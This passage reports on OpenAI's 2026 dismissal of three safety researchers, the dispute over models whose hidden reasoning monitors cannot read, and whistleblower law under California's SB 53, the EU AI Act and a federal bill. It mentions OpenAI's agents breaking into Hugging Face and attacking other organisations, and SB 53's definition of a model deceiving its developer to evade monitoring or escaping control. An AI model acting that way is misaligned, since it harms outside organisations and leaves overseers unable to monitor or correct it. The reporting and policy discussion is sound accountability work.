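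Amodei's second essay also describes a less visible way staff affect these companies, through their choice of employer. He asks new recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi cautions that candidates may cite such reasons partly to please Anthropic. If Amodei is right, though, OpenAI had a practical reason to match the offer of evaluators within days, because the two companies compete for the same researchers, many of whom had just spent a week discussing whether to leave.

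## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In September 2026, while Altman was promising to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, the company was questioning some of its safety researchers about their contacts with outsiders. Around 1 October it dismissed three of them: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they acted within the scope of their jobs, and that the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

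### The argument over hidden reasoning

In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which writes out its steps before it answers. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the insight these written steps give into how models make decisions. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal reconstruction of the case.

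When a model has to write out its intermediate steps to keep reasoning, people can read them. Other designs let a model run its calculations through the same parts of its network several times before it writes anything. Those calculations are long lists of numbers, which nobody can read as an argument. If a problem used to take 40 written steps and a new design handles 30 of them internally, only 10 remain for a monitor to check.

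In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build more opaque models of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid building them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he told the Journal he had discussed with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, he also gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

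Korbak says he too had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. That summer he was the company's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in, which caused friction. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR contracted Greenblatt, whom Balesni was consulting about hidden reasoning, to help analyse the agents' records. Korbak was now working with Greenblatt too, and wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

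Wang's main concern was the speed of AI development. She signed the July letter from AI company staff, and KJZZ reports that the three researchers credit her with coining the term "pacing".

### The leak and the phones

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he said he was worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor. Eight days later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking whether two technical changes to Astra, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight of its agents. The office also wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor.

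OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the source of the leak, since competitors would want to know how Astra worked. Within weeks, an official told staff that the company was investigating. OpenAI's security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. On some of the phones, the investigators found that the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

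Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The researchers denied in their letter that they were the publication's source, and OpenAI does not accuse them of that in its quoted statements. The company has not published what its investigators found in the chats.

Using disappearing messages is stronger evidence of leaking if few innocent people use them. Suppose one in ten of the people OpenAI questioned had leaked something, and nine in ten leakers use such messages. If six in ten innocent researchers also use them, finding them on a phone raises the chance that its owner leaked from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. If only one in ten innocent researchers does, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Korbak says the setting is considered a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If so, the chance would be closer to 14 per cent.

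OpenAI can also object to the setting that deletes messages because a company cannot check what its staff told an outsider once the messages are gone, and several authorities were asking about the incident that Korbak and Greenblatt were discussing. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

### What the three say they were told

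Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. By his account, nobody told him which statements were at issue or when he had made them, or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He later told the Journal that the company had objected to his using "unsanctioned channels" with a third party.

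These two versions are compatible, because Greenblatt was working for METR when Korbak wrote to him on Signal. But they don't make clear what Korbak is accused of doing wrong. The accusation could be that he discussed permitted subjects on an unapproved app, which most employers would handle by telling him to stop, or that he described Astra's design to someone who had no right to know about it.

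Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Both he and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she wrote that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. By her account, IT left the access in place, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately, and asked IT again to remove her access.

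OpenAI's first public statement said the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. Its spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. OpenAI has not said whether it objects to how she used the inbox or to something else. Wang says she shared nothing from the email.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep frontier models monitorable and to let its safety researchers continue talking openly to others in the field. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a "pretext for stepping away from those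 partnerships" (quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

They also defended their conduct, writing that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was making up its internal policies as it went along. Korbak believed he was following the company's rules and norms when he talked to the evaluators. Balesni's work on monitorability required him to talk to people at other organisations, and the letter states that he consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

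In a memo to staff on 7 October, an unnamed OpenAI research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. In a public reply on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised details of contracts with outside assessors in the coming weeks. The company later told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

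The research leaders also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, she made that sort of mistake and reported it at once. Either OpenAI has information that contradicts her account, or it did not apply its own standard.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they share secrets without permission? | No | They mishandled sensitive information; it has not said what | Any surviving messages, and the proposal Balesni sent to Greenblatt |
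| Did OpenAI allow their contacts with outsiders? | Yes; they coordinated with board members and top executives | They acted outside established procedures | Written permissions, and dated rules for staff who worked with METR |
| Did Wang misuse the inbox? | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem; it gave no further details | Her requests to IT, the mailbox's access log and her message to the executive |
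| Was there other misconduct? | OpenAI should put any specific concern to them in writing | Yes, beyond what the letter described | The investigators' report |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For their safety work or their contacts with outsiders | It could no longer trust them with sensitive information | Executives' messages about the decision, and how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules |

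It is undisputed that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, that Wang opened the executive's email, and that all three dismissed researchers had earlier argued for more caution inside OpenAI. The company's statement of 9 October did not challenge Korbak's claim that he had received no written reasons.

The accounts may conflict less than they appear, because the researchers mostly deny leaking, while OpenAI mostly accuses them of mishandling information, a broader term. An employee who discusses an approved subject on an unapproved app has arguably mishandled information without leaking any. Korbak's job also required him to help outsiders understand confidential records, so his denial presumably means that he shared nothing without permission. The dispute then depends largely on what OpenAI had permitted, and written permissions would be much easier to check than deleted messages.

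### Why a leak inquiry cannot settle the motive

A company's investigators can establish that an employee sent a message or opened an email. They are badly placed to establish whether the company retaliated, because they would have to question the executives they work for about why those executives chose dismissal.

Proof that the researchers broke a rule would not settle whether OpenAI retaliated against them. Suppose 20 employees used Signal for work and OpenAI dismissed only three, all critics of its safety decisions. All three would have broken the rule, but the pattern would still suggest retaliation. If OpenAI had dismissed all 20, the three critics' opinions would explain very little. Investigators also questioned other employees in September, and what happened to them is probably the most useful missing fact.

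The subject of the leak also made critics more likely to be suspected. Investigators look for people with knowledge and a motive. The Information's article was about hidden reasoning, so the obvious suspects were employees who knew about the new designs and had objected to them. Even an investigator with no hostility towards critics would have examined critics' phones more often than other people's, and so would have found more of their minor violations. Executives could then have acted on those violations in good faith and still dismissed mostly critics.

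Some evidence favours OpenAI. Pachocki had publicly expressed the same worry as the researchers about models that nobody can monitor. The company had chosen Korbak to work with METR and, according to Balesni, had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. In the same week as the dismissals, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. It also maintained relations with METR and Redwood Research, whose pilot review appeared on 22 October.

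Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for his warnings about monitorability. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In support, the researchers can point to the timing, the lack of written reasons and the friction over METR's access. OpenAI's general assurance that it does not punish dissent is weak evidence, since any company would give it.

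Balesni later raised a less sinister possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as writing that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI had reasons to be nervous that autumn. Its agents had attacked other organisations, details of its newest model had leaked, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

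On the public evidence, OpenAI probably did not dismiss the three simply for their opinions, because its chief scientist held a similar view on monitorability and kept his job. It more plausibly dismissed Balesni and Korbak because their closeness to outsiders had made it lose trust in them. Those dismissals could still be unfair, particularly if OpenAI had asked them to work with those outsiders and never explained the limits. This explanation fits Wang's case poorly, and the public facts do not suggest a better one.

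### Whether staff should be free to talk to outside safety groups

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, posted about the dismissals before the researchers had given their side (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He wrote that Californian law protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably should not be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and withheld judgement until more facts were known.

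Bullock did not explain his opinion in the post, but there are good arguments for it. A government agency has legal duties and answers to elected officials, while anyone can found a safety organisation. If the law protected disclosures to any such group, an employee could give secrets to a friend's non-profit, which might store them carelessly or pass them to a competitor. Courts would also have to decide which groups counted as safety organisations. An employee who believes the public is in danger can already go to the authorities.

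His summary of the law does not rule out the researchers' case, because they had also raised concerns internally and he agrees that the law can protect internal reports. But a less readable model may be dangerous without being illegal, which would be an obstacle for them, as it may be for Kim in his suit against xAI.

The researchers argued in their letter that OpenAI cannot ensure safety alone, and that the freedom to work with independent experts without fear "is itself an essential safety mechanism". The Hugging Face review supports their argument. METR and Redwood Research told the public how many agents had taken part in the attack, and they needed OpenAI's staff to help them understand the records. Monitorability is an even clearer example, because competing companies would have to agree to preserve it, and Balesni could not have worked towards such an agreement by talking only to colleagues.

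Government agencies are also a poor substitute for this sort of work. A researcher with an alarming result needs a specialist who can check within days whether it is real, and she may have nothing to report to an agency until that check is done.

Bullock and the researchers are partly addressing different questions. He opposes legal protection for disclosures a company has not approved, while they want the company to approve more contact with outsiders and explain the limits clearly. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which a company could write without any new law. Anthropic's agreement with METR contains some rules of this kind and excludes model architecture from what staff may share. An Anthropic employee who described a new architecture to METR would therefore also be breaking a rule, but one that was available to read beforehand.

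The dismissals could leave staff afraid even after the dispute ends, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that employees would not tell the auditors "what's really going on". These reports are second-hand and come from people with a grievance. METR could test them by comparing how freely OpenAI's staff talked to it before and after October.

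### Congress and the courts

"Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," Greg Casar said on the day the news broke, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, and he promised to demand transparency. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter containing 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November.

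The lawmakers objected to OpenAI firing "apparent whistleblowers" for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". They thereby accepted part of OpenAI's accusation, although the researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Their first question was still useful, because if OpenAI specified what the three had shared, outsiders could compare the answer with Balesni's claim that he had removed everything sensitive. The company could answer without revealing a design, for instance by stating whether the information concerned Astra's architecture, the Hugging Face records or something else. According to Nolan, Bloomberg had reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may mean its computer systems rather than its models.

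California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a public nuisance and unfair competition case over the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and does not mention the dismissals. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had been transparent and would keep engaging with Bonta's office. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation of the break-in, so either side might want their testimony, which could lead to questions about why they left.

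None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI over the dismissals by early December 2026. If they sued, they might obtain the investigators' report, but OpenAI's lawyers could also question them under oath about every message they remember sending.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

When the lawmakers asked about earlier dismissals, they probably had at least one case in mind. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had also worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

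Aschenbrenner gave his account in June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. He said OpenAI's leaders were unhappy about this and he received a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was a reason it was doing so instead of warning him again.

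The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He called it harmless and said he had checked it for sensitive material first. OpenAI considered it confidential. The company has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagrees with much of what he has since said about its work.

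If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he has stronger evidence of retaliation than the three researchers of 2026, because he says OpenAI itself connected his dismissal to his memo, and none of them claims to have heard anything so direct. But OpenAI also dismissed Izmailov, whom it accused of leaking at the same time, and he is not known to have sent the board a warning. The leak allegation may therefore have been enough by itself. Company politics could also have played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

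In both cases, safety researchers say they removed sensitive details before consulting outside experts, and the company says they broke its rules. Safety researchers consult outsiders more than most staff do, so they would face more accusations of this kind even at a company that treated everyone alike. Aschenbrenner's case should be easier to resolve, because an independent reader could examine his document and decide whether it contained secrets. Korbak and Greenblatt's Signal messages may no longer exist on either man's phone.

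## What the law now requires, and how outsiders grade the companies

According to Digital Policy Alert, a California law took effect on 1 January 2026 that protects some warnings about dangerous AI even if the danger breaks no other law. The law gave the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 a legal argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner lacked in 2024. The European Union extended its whistleblower rules to AI in August, and a federal bill has been before Congress since 2025.

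### Whom SB 53 covers, and what they can report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. It would take 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 calculations a second, almost four months to do that many. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so xAI has to include the revenue of its parent, SpaceX. Figure AI is probably outside the law, unless it has trained a model of that size for its robots.

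Within these companies, the new protection belongs to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and this causes death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt
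- a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

An engineer who tests safeguards clearly meets the definition, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have. The definition does not mention contractors.

A covered employee can report a danger or a violation of the law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident would also have to involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime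 without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The legal threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and wounded 27 others at the school, 35 in all. Even if an employee had predicted that attack exactly and warned that OpenAI's rules on calling the police would fail to prevent it, the employee would not have been describing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

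Reporting a violation is easier, because SB 53 turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. An employee who reported in 2024 that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o would have been reporting a broken promise. A large developer that skips a test required by its framework now breaks California law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

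This protection depends on how precisely the company writes its framework, because an employee cannot easily show that a company has broken a vague commitment. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

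### What the company must do with the report

SB 53 protects an employee's reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish the employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it, and it must tell covered employees about these rights.

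Large developers must run an internal process that accepts anonymous reports. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, leaving out anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

For reports the law covers, these duties fill two gaps in OpenAI's January policy, which sets no deadlines for safety concerns and does not promise regular reports to the board. The law's timetable may still be too slow. An engineer who finds a broken filter two weeks before a launch could see the product released before her first monthly update, and the directors might not hear of the problem for almost three months. SB 53 does not require the company to agree with her, delay the launch or publish anything about her report.

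If the company punishes her, she can sue, and the burden of proof is the same as in Gruendel's and Kim's cases. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, the court must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

Luskin (2025) thought the law missed the mark on whistleblowers, but credited it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff their rights.

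### One warning, four recipients

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests how well a large developer's models can hack. She writes a note warning that nobody monitors the models during these tests, so they could break out and attack other companies before anyone noticed. Her employer fires her for it. Whether the firing is legal depends mostly on who received the note.

Besides SB 53, she can use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the general law Gruendel and Kim rely on. LawAI explains that it covers employees' reports of legal violations, whether made to a government agency or within the company.

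| Recipient of the note | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe the gap creates a catastrophic danger or violates SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably believes the gap breaks a law |
| California's attorney general | Protected on the same conditions | Protected on the same condition |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not protected | Not protected |
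| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

Before she sends the note to her manager, the engineer should read the company's framework. If the framework promises to monitor such tests, she can quote the promise and report a violation, which both laws cover. Otherwise she has to argue that the danger is catastrophic, and only SB 53 will help her. That argument is easier to make now than it was in the spring of 2026, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face and Amodei has warned of far greater damage from a similar swarm.

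The same conditions apply if she writes to the attorney general, and she can use the state's whistleblower hotline. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, but SB 53 does not list it among the protected recipients. If she wrote there, she would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires her to have a violation to report.

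Neither law protects an employee who writes to an outside evaluator, even one who works in her office. A METR researcher at Anthropic is neither her manager nor a covered employee. Anthropic allows its staff to talk to METR, so it would struggle to justify dismissing someone for doing so within the agreed limits, but she would be relying on the company's permission rather than a statute. Writing to a journalist is no safer. Bullock made the same point about private groups and the press when Nolan reported on the dismissals at OpenAI.

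If the engineer writes to both the attorney general and a journalist, her report to the attorney general remains protected. But the company can argue that it dismissed her for writing to the journalist, and it wins if it proves this to the required standard.

The new protection would not cover a colleague who trains models and has no responsibility for safety, but section 1102.5 would still protect him if he reported a violation of SB 53 to his manager or the state.

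The same reasoning applies to Balesni and Korbak, the researchers OpenAI dismissed. SB 53 could protect their internal warnings about monitorability if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model nobody can monitor posed a catastrophic danger, but it would not protect anything they told Ryan Greenblatt.

### The European rules

Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Protection against retaliation for these reports began on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

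The AI Office had already opened an encrypted reporting channel for people who work with AI providers. They can write in any official EU language, and can receive updates and answer questions anonymously. Until August, however, confidentiality was their main protection.

eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines. The AI Office confirms that it has received a report within seven working days, and within 14 it tells the sender whether it is competent to handle the matter. It reports on follow-up measures within three months, or six in exceptional cases. SB 53 sets no deadline for California's attorney general to answer an employee.

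Members of the public have a separate complaint tool, as CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains. They can use it only for systems that the AI Office alone supervises. According to PPC Land, these include most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

The European rules are narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because the report must concern an infringement of the AI Act. An employee who thinks a lawful model is dangerous has to connect the danger to one of the Act's duties. But the rules may allow reports to more recipients, as OpenAI acknowledges in the European appendix to its policy. In Paris, the law might protect the engineer's note to the journalist if she had first reported internally and the company had not acted in time.

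The European protection may do little for staff in California, where many of the models are made. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. Kim says his supervisor at xAI tried to misrepresent measurements to avoid a European audit, which the AI Office would want to know about. But xAI dismissed him almost a year before the European protection began, and a Californian court might not have applied it anyway.

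### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025, Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. According to MeriTalk, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led a matching bill in the House.

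The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect people who report security weaknesses that could let foreign governments or others steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about foreign spies fits that description well.

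The bill would protect employees who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Reports to an evaluator or a journalist would still not be protected. According to Congress.wiki, an employee would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. An employee who won could get the job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

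Accounts differ on whether the bill itself covers independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists them among those covered. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes them as added in a later version, which Grassley and Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

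Neither version had become law by late 2026. The original bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also in trouble by mid-November, mainly because of disputes over military spending and Iran (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

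Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the bill's six Senate sponsors are Democrats, so it has a reasonable chance of returning.

Another federal proposal could take protection away. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make developers of the most capable models publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits. It came out of a larger package called the Great American AI Act, whose draft would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of the package's co-author, Lori Trahan, as saying that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".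 The draft includes whistleblower protections, but staff in California would be worse off if Congress replaced SB 53's duties with weaker ones. Section 1102.5 would probably still apply, because the draft does not override some general state laws.

Staff in New York may be protected even without the state's frontier law. Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws generally protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception. They do not name Illinois as an exception, so an employee there who wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law has less reason to expect protection.

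### Should the law protect more warnings?

For decades, federal law has protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this standard suits AI better than the one in California's SB 53, and they write that courts have not required a catastrophe. A flaw that could kill ten people would probably meet the federal standard, but it falls far short of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people.

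In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would be little use to her, because a chatbot that harms many children in separate conversations does not injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

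The argument for covering contractors is simpler. Companies use them to test models, and they can find the same flaws as employees. A company can also end a contract without having to dismiss anyone.

The most serious objection concerns trade secrets and security, since each person who receives a report about a weak safeguard could leak it. SB 53 deals with this partly by limiting the recipients. It also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other authorities. The objection is therefore fairly weak against reports to government, but much stronger against a law protecting disclosures to any safety group or newspaper. A legislature could partly address it by approving particular evaluators and setting rules for how they store what they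 receive.

A broader standard could also turn ordinary disagreements into legal disputes. Researchers often think a colleague's decision is dangerous, and if one of them said so, a manager who later wanted to dismiss that researcher for poor work would have to worry about a lawsuit. But under these laws the company can still reject a warning, as long as it doesn't punish the employee for giving it. The employee must also have reasonable grounds and describe a specific danger, so a general feeling that the company is moving too fast doesn't qualify.

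The complaint about duplicated law also has some merit. A Californian engineer who reports a violation may already have two state laws to choose from, and the federal bill would add a third with different recipients and remedies. She might need a lawyer to decide where to send her report. The overlap is smallest where a danger breaks no law, so Congress could achieve most of what Sayidali and colleagues want by protecting those reports and leaving the rest to existing statutes. A federal law would still help staff in states with weaker rules. It would also bar contracts that commit employees in advance to private arbitration, an issue raised by Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

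### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that the companies could fill in. It then averaged the grades that seven experts gave each company in six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
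|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported mainly that companies had weakened their commitments as their models improved. OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ in the previous edition and xAI's from a D, while Meta's had risen from a D.

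Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. They cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and record. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. Sixteen of the survey's 34 questions are about whistleblowing.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) has used detailed criteria to judge the quality of companies' reporting policies. A policy should protect the reporter's identity, give examples of forbidden retaliation, and state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports. It should also protect responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed. The company should watch for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. OpenAI's January policy is weak on this last point because it provides only for a possible check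 30 to 45 days after the company closes certain cases.

The governance grade combines written policy with conduct, and each expert decides how to weight the indicators. Suppose a company earns an A (4 points) for publishing its policy, an A for the policy's quality, a C (2 points) for its structure and an F (0 points) for how it treats people who speak up. An expert who weights the four equally gives it 2.5, a C+. An expert who gives half the weight to conduct and divides the rest equally gives it 1.67, a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how the experts weighted the indicators.

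The institute criticised Meta mainly for how it treated dissent, not for how it had written its policy. It had much less to grade at companies with no clear reporting channel, such as Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute noted that nobody had reported incidents at these companies, but that is not reassuring if staff have nowhere to report a problem.

OpenAI's C is also out of date as a judgement of conduct, because the institute stopped collecting evidence more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in and about four months before the three dismissals. The next edition can take these events into account, though the experts will have to deal with disputed facts.

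The survey also has a weakness, because the company answers it, and an executive can describe the reporting channel accurately without knowing whether staff trust it. Still, four of the five American companies were responding by December 2025, with Meta the exception, according to the institute's president, Max Tegmark (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 Meta had answered and xAI had not. Tegmark cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress.

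### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign on Capitol Hill to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in full. Its *AI Companies* lists what a policy should include: who is protected, what they can report and to whom, how the company investigates, and what support and outside options they have. As a second step, AIWI wants companies to publish evidence that the policies work.

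When it launched its campaign, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had already published its policy. Within six months, Anthropic had released its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI had published a revised policy, but Google, Meta and xAI still had not published theirs. The campaign may have led Anthropic to publish sooner, but OpenAI says it was already working on its revision.

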